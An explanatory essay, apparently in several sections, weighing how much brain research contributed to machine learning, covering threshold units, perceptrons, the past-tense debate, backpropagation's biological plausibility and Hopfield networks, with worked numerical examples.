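# How Much Neuroscience Has Contributed to Progress in Machine Learning

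## What would count as brain research driving machine learning?

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to data, unlike older programs, which followed rules written by a programmer. Neuroscience is the study of nervous systems, including nerve cells, the connections between them (synapses) and the circuits they form. The most successful machine-learning programs are called neural networks, and many histories say that engineers learned their main methods from the brain. Other histories treat the brain as a loose analogy and give most of the credit to mathematics, engineering and faster computers.

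Alexandre Pouget, a theoretical neuroscientist, remarked in Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* that researchers had been debating for 30 years which field contributes to which. They still disagree. The title of The Transmitter's interview with the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), states one view. A day before it appeared, the neuroscientist Renato Duarte wrote in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery". Both views could be right, since one field can start another and then add little to it.

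The answer affects how much we should expect further brain research to advance AI, including work towards brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain as a computer program. If findings about the brain supplied working parts of today's systems, new findings might supply more. But if researchers mainly took a general picture and motivation from the brain, most of that benefit has probably arrived already.

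### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network consists of many small calculators called units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is an adjustable offset and f is some simple curve, for example one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. The unit stands in for a nerve cell and the weight for the strength of a synapse. Units sit in layers. The first layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, every later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. "Deep" learning means learning with many layers.

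The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the program calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

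Here η is the size of the step. For example, a single unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and no offset has an output of 0.6. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.16, and the gradients are −0.8 for the first weight and −0.4 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.88 and −0.36, the output rises to 0.7, and the error falls to 0.09. Training a large network repeats this process many times, adjusting billions of weights at once.

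In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through everything that comes after it. Backpropagation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the error through the layers. *The Science of Deep Learning*, a textbook by Drori, traces the networks to neurons but calls this way of training them very different from biological learning. So the idea for a network can come from the brain even when the method for training it comes from calculus.

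In reinforcement learning, by contrast, nobody supplies the right answers. A program (the "agent") observes its situation, acts, and now and then receives a reward, such as points in a video game. It has to learn which action in each situation brings the most reward over the long run. Much of the difficulty is that the reward may come long after the action that earned it.

### Three papers

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, and three of his colleagues there make the case for studying the brain in a survey, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017). They argue that the space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, that few of those designs work, and that the human brain is the only proof that any of them does. They say brain research can both suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones. If neuroscientists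 find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, the engineers have a reason to keep developing it even while its results disappoint.

"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" focuses on the brain's goals and algorithms. Its approach differs from efforts such as the Blue Brain Project, which tries to reproduce neural circuits in detail. At the level of goals and algorithms, the paper traces both deep learning and reinforcement learning to neuroscience, and adds newer work on attention, two kinds of memory, and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

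Two remarks in the survey complicate its thesis. In their conclusion, Hassabis and his colleagues acknowledge that neuroscience's contributions "have rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions"; more often, it raised questions and provided initial leads. They also say that AI researchers sometimes drew on neuroscience without acknowledging it. That may well be true, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because a paper that never mentions the brain can still count as evidence for it.

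A larger group went further. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI. In the published version, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) changed "important" to "essential". The historical examples hardly changed, though they now had to show that AI could not have made this progress without neuroscience, not just that neuroscience sped it up. The 27 authors include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, so the claim does not come only from neuroscientists praising their own subject. The paper is also an argument for funding, and its abstract goes straight from the history to a call for investment in NeuroAI, research that joins the two fields. The authors concede that the findings AI draws on are often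 decades old.

Anthony Zador, the first author, later conceded more in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*. He called transformers, the network design behind large language models, "almost a counterexample" to NeuroAI's successes. He said they don't resemble anything he expects to find in a brain, and he attributed their success to how well they suit current graphics chips.

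In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) reviewed the standard examples and concluded that AI researchers had taken only loose inspiration from the brain, and that most of the ideas had passed from AI to neuroscience. He looked closely at two examples and found that the designers of image-recognition networks contradicted the physiology they cited, and that biology played very little part in the origin of reinforcement learning.

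Gershman's general argument is that computational principles cannot be read directly from measurements. To find an algorithm in the electrical activity of nerve cells, a physiologist must already know what kind of structure she is looking for. A data-analysis program doesn't remove this need, since somebody has to interpret its output. The theories that neuroscientists have used for this came largely from outside neuroscience. Information theory gave them models of efficient coding in the senses, Fourier analysis a way to describe how the visual system handles fine and coarse detail, statistical mechanics a model of memory, and statistical decision theory a model of how evidence builds up towards a choice.

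Gershman accepts the reply that inspiration has to be loose because nobody could carry over every biological detail. But he points out that this risks making the word "inspiration" meaningless. Anyone who wants the word to mean something has to say which details are worth carrying over, and they first need a computational theory to choose them.

This seems right, but it does not establish Gershman's conclusion about which way ideas flowed. Data without theory yield little in physics either, yet experiments have still contributed to physics. An engineer who already has a framework might still learn a detail from a brain recording that she would never have thought of. Whether that happened is a historical question, and the two sides are closer on it than they sound. Hassabis and his colleagues admit that whole solutions were seldom transferred from neuroscience to machine learning, and Gershman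 admits that the brain inspired people. They disagree about how much of the progress depended on that inspiration.

### Neuroscience or psychology?

Some of the disagreement comes from how broadly people define "neuroscience". Hassabis and his colleagues use the word "in the widest possible sense", to include psychology. That definition makes the list of brain-inspired methods much longer.

Reinforcement learning shows how work from psychology can be credited to neuroscience. The 2017 survey counts it as a contribution of neuroscience. Two weeks later, *AI and Neuroscience* (2017), by three of the same authors, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, said the original idea came from theories of animal learning in psychology. A more recent review, *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), calls neuroscience's influence on AI "undeniable" and, in the next sentence, gives research on animal conditioning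 as the example. In a classic conditioning experiment, the researcher sounds a tone, gives a dog some food, and measures how much it salivates at the next tone, all of which can be done without examining the dog's brain.

In practice, too, some AI researchers have had closer ties to psychology than to neuroscience. Richards (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, recalls that early AI researchers who built programs from logic and hand-written rules played down neuroscience but looked for links with psychology and linguistics. Zador told Middlebrooks that the "connectionists" of the 1980s, who used neural networks to explain human thought, came mostly from psychology.

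The line between neuroscience and psychology is not always clear. Theories of memory, for instance, rest on behavioural tests as well as on recordings from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, so one has to ask which kind of evidence the engineers used. But the distinction matters a lot for forecasting what brain research will do for AI. Money for mapping synapses does not pay for more conditioning experiments, and a success that came from psychology is little evidence of how useful the map would be.

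### Five kinds of influence

"Inspired by the brain" covers at least five different relations, and they have very different consequences for what new research could add.

The most demanding standard is that engineers copy a specific mechanism. Physiologists report what a particular circuit does, and an engineer builds a program that does the same. If this happened often, we would expect new findings about circuits to keep leading to advances in machine learning.

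A general analogy requires much less knowledge of the brain. Someone could get from an elementary account of the brain the idea that many simple connected units might compute, and might learn by changing their connections. In *NeuroAI*, his essay on the field's history in The Transmitter, Zador identifies the lasting borrowing as the idea that synapses are the adjustable part of a network. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey, lists four elements that deep learning took from biological networks: units, all-or-none responses, depth and learnable weights. These features are very broad, and the survey describes depth mathematically, as the capacity to approximate any function. Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence. *The many faces of deep learning* (2019) notes that many of the field's terms, including "attention" and "short-term memory", come from neuroscience and cognitive science.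 In *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, a report on a Stanford symposium, Huckins states that "ChatGPT wouldn't exist without neuroscience" and adds that neural networks did not get their name by coincidence. The name is indeed no coincidence, but it reflects an analogy and doesn't show whether anyone copied a mechanism.

Another possible influence is motive. According to Hassabis and colleagues, founding figures such as Warren McCulloch and Geoffrey Hinton set out to understand how the brain works. A conviction that the brain must work by something like a neural network could keep a researcher going through years of poor results, and so affect the field's history without contributing any usable facts.

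Some people also moved between the fields or did not see them as separate. Hassabis and colleagues write that much of the key work on neural networks in the late twentieth century took place in psychology and neurophysiology departments. Zador remembers computational neuroscience and artificial neural networks as "two sides of the same coin" when he was a graduate student in the late 1980s, but by the time he was a postdoctoral researcher he felt he had to pick one. Still, a scientist who changes departments brings mathematics and programming as well as biology, so a career alone does not show which of these led to the scientist's contributions.

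In the last relation, convergence, engineers invent a method and neuroscientists later find something like it in the brain. Hassabis and his colleagues call this validation. Gershman thinks it is a more realistic use of neuroscience than inspiration, a sort of extra benchmark for algorithms, although he says resembling the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good. Convergence cannot explain where a method came from, but it could still speed up progress if it led a laboratory to keep working on a method it would otherwise have dropped. Showing this would require evidence of that decision.

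### Four questions for every case

To tell these relations apart in a particular case, it helps to ask:

1. What did anyone know about the brain, and when?
2. Do the inventors' own papers show that they used it?
3. Did the borrowed feature do the work?
4. Was there a source outside brain research?

Publication dates can quickly settle whether a finding about the brain could have inspired an algorithm. Zador and colleagues cite a 1997 paper on dopamine cells, among other sources, for the inspiration behind reinforcement learning, but Richard Sutton had already published one of the field's central algorithms in 1988.

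The inventors' papers need more careful reading. A sentence about the brain in an introduction may have been added after the method already worked. Researchers may also borrow from neuroscience without saying so, so the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that they didn't. The best evidence is a design choice that the authors justify with a physiological finding and that would seem odd without it. What they wrote at the time should count for more than what they said in an interview thirty years later.

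Even when a borrowing from neuroscience is documented, the borrowed feature may not contribute to the system's performance. An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what is lost, can show whether it does. If engineers later replace the feature with something unbiological and the system runs as well or better, the feature's likeness to the brain was probably not the reason for its success. Neuroscience would still deserve some credit if the engineers needed a first working version before they could improve on it.

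The question about outside sources is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened without brain research. If statistics, physics, signal processing or psychology offered the same idea at about the same time, brain research may have brought the method forward by only a few years, or not at all. The closest thing to a test is whether someone with no interest in brains invented the same method independently.

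## Did neural networks and backpropagation come from the study of brain and mind?

Neural networks descend from a model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, published in 1943. The model could not learn. The historian Tara Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, looks for the origins of their collaboration in institutions as well as ideas. The 1943 paper combines physiology with symbolic logic, and it is fairly easy to see which parts came from each.

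### The threshold unit

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began with physiologists' measurements of nerve cells. A nerve cell sends an impulse when the excitation reaching it passes a threshold, and stronger excitation does not produce a bigger impulse. Nobody had seen a single synapse trigger an impulse. Several neighbouring synapses had to be active within about a quarter of a millisecond, and the impulse followed more than half a millisecond later. Some synapses stopped a cell from firing, but physiologists did not know how.

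McCulloch and Pitts reduced this to five assumptions. A cell either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active together. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse keeps the cell silent. Finally, the wiring never changes. If each input is 0 or 1 and time runs in steps of one synaptic delay, a cell with threshold θ fires at time t when

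x₁(t−1) + … + xₙ(t−1) ≥ θ

and no inhibitory input was active at t−1. With two inputs, a threshold of 1 makes the cell compute "or" and a threshold of 2 makes it compute "and".

They applied this to an illusion and reproduced it with a handful of threshold units. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold. In their network, the "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor was active for two time steps in a row. The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor was active, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped.

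McCulloch and Pitts took their notation and style of argument from the logicians Rudolf Carnap, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. They proved that their units can express any statement built from "and", "or" and "not" about recent inputs (with a small restriction to rule out cells that fire when nothing has happened). They also proved that many physiological details make no difference. For example, an inhibitory synapse might block a cell completely or only raise its threshold. For any network built on one assumption, a network built on the other gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same speed. So they needed very little physiology beyond the threshold and the all-or-none impulse.

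McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning alters the nervous system, but they set it aside. They argued that a changing network always has an unchanging equivalent, and warned that this equivalence was formal and did not explain learning. Their 1943 network therefore had nothing to train. The paper's most immediate effect may have been on ordinary computers. Zador points out in The Transmitter that it was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer.

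### Hebb and Rosenblatt

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a way for the wiring to change. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) he suggested that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them becomes stronger. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural networks compute and learn, give the usual modern form of the rule, in which the change in a weight is proportional to the product of the two cells' activities:

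Δwᵢⱼ = η xᵢxⱼ

If activities are never negative, weights can only grow under this rule, so later versions add a term that makes them decay.

Hebb's 1949 proposal about synapses was a guess, based largely on psychology. Physiologists first described a long-lasting strengthening of synapses after activity in 1973. Frank Rosenblatt, who took a great deal from Hebb, thought that Hebb's physiology only suggested what sort of tissue might underlie behaviour, and that Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour.

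Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, set out to supply one. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he asked how the brain senses and stores information, and how the stored information affects behaviour. He thought physiologists had made appreciable progress only on sensing. On storage and its effects, they had supplied a "few relevant facts", which nobody had yet combined into an acceptable theory. He assumed that the brain's wiring is largely random at birth, that activity changes it, and that similar stimuli come to excite the same cells. He took these assumptions about learning from Hebb, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had written a book on perception, and from two other theorists.

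The perceptron had a "retina" of light-sensitive points, a layer of association units with random connections to the retina, and response units that gave the answer. Rosenblatt kept the all-or-none threshold unit from earlier models but replaced their logic with probability theory, because he wanted to analyse networks whose exact wiring nobody knew. In his simplest learning rule, an active association unit gained "value", so that its impulses had more effect next time. He described "value", the quantity that changed during learning, as the one hypothetical quantity in the theory.

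Two details in the paper show how much the biology helped. In the full design, some units receive connections that cluster around one point of the retina. Rosenblatt said physiological evidence seemed to support this arrangement and that it helped detect contours, but he left it out of the simplified machine he analysed. He also described a version with what he called more plausible biological assumptions, in which each association unit either always excites or always inhibits. This version worked about as well as the less biological one but was less efficient.

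The learning rule that later textbooks call the perceptron rule comes from Rosenblatt's work of a few years afterwards. The unit outputs y = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ and y = 0 otherwise. If d is the right answer, then after each example

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(d − y)xᵢ
new θ = old θ − η(d − y)

A perceptron's weights and threshold stay the same when its answer is right. If the unit should have fired but did not, the weights from its active inputs go up and its threshold goes down. If it fired when it should not have, those weights go down and the threshold goes up. This rule requires a teacher to supply the right answer, d. Hebb's rule has no such term, and no finding about synapses had suggested a teacher of this kind.

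The press was enthusiastic about Rosenblatt's perceptron, but his own paper was more careful. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the machine he built was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors, and the New York Times reported on it in July 1958 under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt wrote that the perceptron could learn to name the object on the left, but that "name the object left of the square" was generally too hard for it because it could not handle relations between stimuli.

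A single threshold unit cannot even compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To do so it would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights that work.

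Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. One computes "or", the other computes "and", and the output unit fires when "or" is on and "and" is off. McCulloch and Pitts could have wired this by hand, but getting a network to learn it was difficult. Rosenblatt's machine had a middle layer, but its incoming connections were fixed. The perceptron rule needs a right answer for every unit it trains, and nobody can say in advance what that is for a middle ("hidden") unit. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis of what perceptrons without trained hidden units could not do, which Zador says set off the first "neural network winter", when interest in the field collapsed.

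### Parallel distributed processing

Much of the revival came from people who wanted to explain the mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland, both psychologists, published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing* with Geoffrey Hinton and other colleagues from psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, physics and mathematics. They proposed that perceiving, remembering and speaking arise from many simple units that excite and inhibit one another at the same time, and that a person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between those units. Most theories at the time described thought as applying rules to symbols, one step after another.

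The group called its units "neuron-like", but it trained its models towards a measure of success from outside the network rather than trying to recreate a biological learning rule. McClelland recalled this at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), and added that today's GPT models draw on some of the group's ideas.

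The group's most disputed model learned the past tense of English verbs. Children learn it in roughly three stages. At first they use a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and get them right ("went", "came"). Later they add "-ed" to verbs they previously got right, producing "goed" or "wented", and can also form the past tense of invented verbs, turning "rick" into "ricked". Eventually the correct irregular forms return. Many linguists took the middle stage as proof that the child had discovered a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a network could behave as if it followed the rule without containing it, much as a honeycomb gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on one another.

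Their network connected a layer of input units, which encoded the sound of the verb stem, directly to a layer of output units, which encoded the sound of the past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of phonetic features across three neighbouring sounds. Each layer had 460 units, making 211,600 connections, according to the University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012). The connections all started at zero, and the network learned by the perceptron rule. An output unit switched on with a probability that rose with its input. Rumelhart and McClelland included this randomness partly to slow learning, so that regular verbs would interfere with irregular ones for longer.

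They trained it first on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 420 verbs, most of them regular. When they added the new verbs, the network began to regularize irregular verbs it had already learned, as children do, and then slowly recovered. After 84,000 training steps, it got almost all of the 420 right.

In a long critique, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince objected that the network made childlike errors because Rumelhart and McClelland had suddenly added many regular verbs to its training, whereas the share of regular verbs in children's vocabularies shows no such jump. The network also represented only the sounds of verbs, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. And it produced some very unchildlike answers for new verbs, such as "membled" for "mailed". Pinker and Prince accepted that people might store irregular verbs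 in something like a network but held that regular verbs need a rule. Later experiments gave this some support. People readily added "-ed" to invented verbs whether or not they resembled real ones ("plip", "ploamph"), while whether the network did so depended heavily on the resemblance.

The objection about the sudden increase in vocabulary was the easiest to answer. In *From rote learning to system building*, Plunkett and Marchman trained a network with a hidden layer on a gradually growing vocabulary, and it still moved from rote learning to regularizing with a single mechanism. McClelland and Patterson used data on children and adults to argue against the idea that people acquire a rule. They reasoned that a rule should make regular past tenses appear suddenly, regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, but children acquire them gradually, and both sound and meaning matter.

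Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was still unclear who had won, though they found that language researchers had absorbed the model's core ideas. Since then, large language models have learned to inflect English verbs almost perfectly without being given the rule. This shows that a network can do it, but leaves open how children do it, which is the question Pinker and Prince cared about. Much of the evidence in the debate consisted of children's mistakes and adults' judgements about odd verbs. Later the two sides also argued over patients with aphasia, Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease, some of whom have more trouble with regular verbs and others with irregular ones. That evidence concerns the brain, but Rumelhart and McClelland had built their model years earlier without it.

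### Backpropagation

The original past-tense network had no hidden layer and could use the perceptron rule. For hidden units the group needed something else. The smallest network that shows the method has one input x, one hidden unit and one output unit:

h = σ(wx)
y = vh
E = ½(y − d)²

Here w and v are the weights, d is the right answer and E is the error. The hidden unit's function is σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 whose slope is h(1 − h). The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 later.

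The output weight is the easy one. If v rises slightly, y rises by h times as much, and the error changes by (y − d) times that:

∂E/∂v = (y − d) · h

The hidden weight affects the error only through the hidden unit and then the output unit, so by the chain rule its gradient is a product of the effects along the way:

∂E/∂w = (y − d) · v · h(1 − h) · x

Read from left to right, the calculation starts with the error at the output, moves back across the connection v and through the hidden unit's curve, and ends at the input. Where a hidden unit feeds several others, its share of the error is the sum of what comes back along all its outgoing connections. The program can then repeat the step for the layer below.

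Suppose x = 2, w = 0, v = 1.2 and the right answer d is 1. The hidden unit outputs σ(0) = 0.5, so the network's output y is 0.6 and the error is 0.08. Going backwards, y − d is −0.4, so the gradient is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 for v and −0.4 × 1.2 × 0.25 × 2 = −0.24 for w. With a step size of 0.5, v becomes 1.3 and w becomes 0.12. The hidden unit now outputs about 0.56 and the network about 0.73, and the error falls to about 0.037 without anyone having specified what the hidden unit should output.

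Backpropagation is also efficient. It computes all the gradients in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. A program could find the same gradients by changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed what hidden units could learn this way. In one test, a network had to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so the task is impossible without hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network had found a solution that needed only two hidden units. In another test, they trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are, in two family trees, one English and one Italian. It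 got the remaining four right. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and the inputs contained nothing else about them, yet some hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family.

Seppo Linnainmaa, working in numerical analysis, and Paul Werbos, working on prediction and control, derived the method in the 1970s, before Rumelhart and his colleagues did. Their 1986 paper cites neither of them among its four references, though it credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with discovering variants independently. The mathematics was much the same each time, and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes backpropagation as an instance of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, a general technique for computing derivatives. Rumelhart and his colleagues added a demonstration that hidden units trained this way form useful representations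 of their own, the result that psychologists interested in networks had been waiting for.

### Does the brain do anything like it?

The 1986 paper concedes at the end that the procedure, in its current form, is "not a plausible model of learning in brains". The algorithm came first, and the paper then suggested looking for more biologically plausible ways to do gradient descent because its results made the search seem worthwhile.

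Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, made the objection famous. He knew the work well and had written a chapter for *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) complained that most of these networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes his judgement that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation".

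The worked example shows one reason. To adjust w, the calculation multiplied by v, the strength of the connection from the hidden unit to the output. Impulses travel one way along an axon, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards with the same strengths, and nobody knows what would keep the two sets matched. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Al Mubasher and Awad list several other problems. A synapse would need an error signal computed elsewhere and afterwards, and the cell would have to retain its earlier activity until that signal arrived. Real neurons also fire in all-or-none spikes, which have no useful slope for the chain rule.

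Researchers have since relaxed these requirements one at a time. In feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random connections, and the forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Surprisingly, this works, but it works badly on hard problems. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories, it reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Variants that adjust the backward connections towards the forward ones nearly close the gap, because this makes them more like backpropagation. In Al Mubasher and Awad's figures, one such variant classified 76.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation with the same network.

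Rules that use only information available at the synapse lag further behind. One biologically observed rule strengthens a synapse if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens it if the order is reversed. A network of spiking units trained with this rule reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, a much easier test than ImageNet. Spiking networks have passed 85% on ImageNet, but their designers trained them with backpropagation, replacing the spike with a smooth curve to calculate the gradients. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. Hardware complicates the comparison because today's chips are built for the large, dense multiplications that backpropagation needs. Chips designed for spiking networks exist, but work on them has not produced a competitive learning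 rule either.

Evidence from living brains has come more slowly. In 1997, the UC San Diego press release *Strategy Used by Artificial Neural Nets Discovered in Memory Systems* announced that neurobiologists had found a counterpart of at least part of backpropagation in brain tissue. But in late 2025, *The brain as a blueprint* still called backpropagation "famously biologically implausible".

The best recent evidence comes from mice. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the brain sends individual neurons their own teaching signals or broadcasts one signal, such as a burst of dopamine, to all of them. This is normally impossible to test because nobody knows whether a given neuron should become more or less active. The experimenters therefore set the rule themselves. They picked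 two intermingled groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and rewarded the mouse when one group became more active and the other less.

The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* reports the results, which appeared in Nature in February 2026. The mice learned the task within a week. As they learned, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. When the team suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn. Mark Harnett, who led the work, called it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals.

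This is a real advance and weakens Crick's side of the argument, but it is still some way from showing that the brain uses backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues note that nearly all modern learning algorithms tailor their signals to individual units, including some designed as alternatives to backpropagation. The experimenters also tied the chosen neurons directly to the reward, so the result does not show whether the brain can pass errors back through several layers, which is the hard part. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) models cortical circuits that do this with separate populations of neurons for representations and errors, but it shows only that such circuits are possible.

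There is also a limit to what a resemblance between backpropagation and learning in the brain would show. As *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) points out, any animal that gets better at a task must, by definition, have changed its neurons in a direction that reduces error. We don't yet know how the brain works out that direction. If it uses something close to backpropagation, that would be a striking case of convergence, but the discovery could not have inspired an algorithm published forty years earlier. For most of those forty years, neuroscientists told engineers that the brain probably did not work this way, and the engineers were right to keep using backpropagation anyway.

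### Dividing the credit

*NeuroAI and Beyond* makes the strongest claim for neuroscience. It lists McCulloch and Pitts's neuron and Rosenblatt's learning machine among advances that each came from "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". That is a fair description of McCulloch and Pitts's neuron, a simple threshold unit, because they explicitly started from measured properties of nerve cells and built their model around them.

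The argument that neural networks came from findings about the brain is much less convincing for learning. Rosenblatt had no finding about synaptic change to draw on, only the proposals of Hebb and other theorists. The all-or-none threshold, the most specifically neural feature of the 1943 model, was based on a finding, but it had to be replaced before networks with hidden layers could learn by backpropagation. The gradient of an all-or-none unit is zero almost everywhere, so Rumelhart and his colleagues used a smooth curve instead. They kept the weighted sum, partly because it made the learning procedure much simpler.

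Cognitive psychology has a good claim to having posed the problem that backpropagation solved, which was how a network could invent its own internal categories. Engineers could already fit a formula to data, but the people who most wanted a network to do this were trying to explain how minds do it, and they kept working on networks when few others would. Hebb and Rosenblatt were psychologists, and Rumelhart and Williams worked at an institute for cognitive science. Hinton was in a computer science department but had studied psychology. Psychologists took the method itself from calculus, since neither experiments on human behaviour nor recordings from neurons had suggested the chain rule.

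Neuroscience's remaining contribution is the general picture of many simple cells whose connections change with experience. This picture was very valuable because it gave Rosenblatt and the 1980s group something to build and a reason to think it could work. But it required very little knowledge of the brain. Physiologists had established its factual parts before 1943, and the idea that connections change with experience was still a conjecture when Rosenblatt built a machine based on it.

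## What did Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines take from the brain, and what from physics?

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a neural network that works as an associative memory, which can recall a whole item from part of it. His paper, *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, uses the example of the reference "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". Someone who remembers only "Wannier, 1941" can often recall the rest, and may do so even if they misspell the name as "Vannier". An ordinary computer memory can't do this, because a program needs an item's address to fetch it.

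Kramers and Wannier's paper is about magnets, and much of Hopfield's model also came from the physics of magnets. He had been applying physics to biological molecules when an invitation to a neuroscience meeting got him interested in the brain, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). Each atom in a magnetic material acts as a tiny magnet that influences its neighbours, and whole regions of atoms end up pointing the same way. Hopfield asked whether memory could arise similarly from large numbers of neurons, without a circuit that had evolved specifically for it.

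### Recall as rolling downhill

Every unit in a Hopfield network connects to every other unit. A unit's state s is 1 if it is firing and −1 if it is not. (Hopfield mostly wrote 0 instead of −1, but he noted that the version with −1 can store more.) To store a set of patterns, the program sets the weight between units i and j to

wᵢⱼ = Σ pᵢpⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the states of the two units in a pattern and the sum runs over all the stored patterns. Each pattern in which the two units agree adds 1 to the weight, and each pattern in which they differ subtracts 1. No unit connects to itself.

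To recall a pattern, the program sets the units to a damaged or incomplete version of it and then updates them one at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs,

hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ

and becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. This continues until no unit changes any more.

Hopfield showed that the process has to stop by giving each state of the network an "energy",

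E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where the sum counts each pair of units once. When unit i changes, the energy changes by −hᵢ times the change in sᵢ. The unit always moves towards the sign of hᵢ, so the energy can only fall. The network behaves like a ball rolling through hilly country until it comes to rest in a valley, and the storage rule puts the valleys where the memories are.

Suppose a network of four units stores the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight is 1 between the first and third units and between the second and fourth, and −1 for the other four pairs. In the stored pattern, every one of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy, which makes −6. Now flip the first unit, so that the state is (−1, −1, 1, −1). The three pairs that include this unit now contribute +1 each, the other three still contribute −1, and the energy is 0. When the first unit's turn comes, its total input is

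h₁ = (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

so it switches back to 1, and the energy drops to −6. If another unit's turn comes first, that unit stays as it is, because two of its three inputs tell it to.

The state (−1, 1, 1, −1), which has two wrong units, is as close to the stored pattern as to its mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1), which also has an energy of −6. The network may settle on either, depending on chance.

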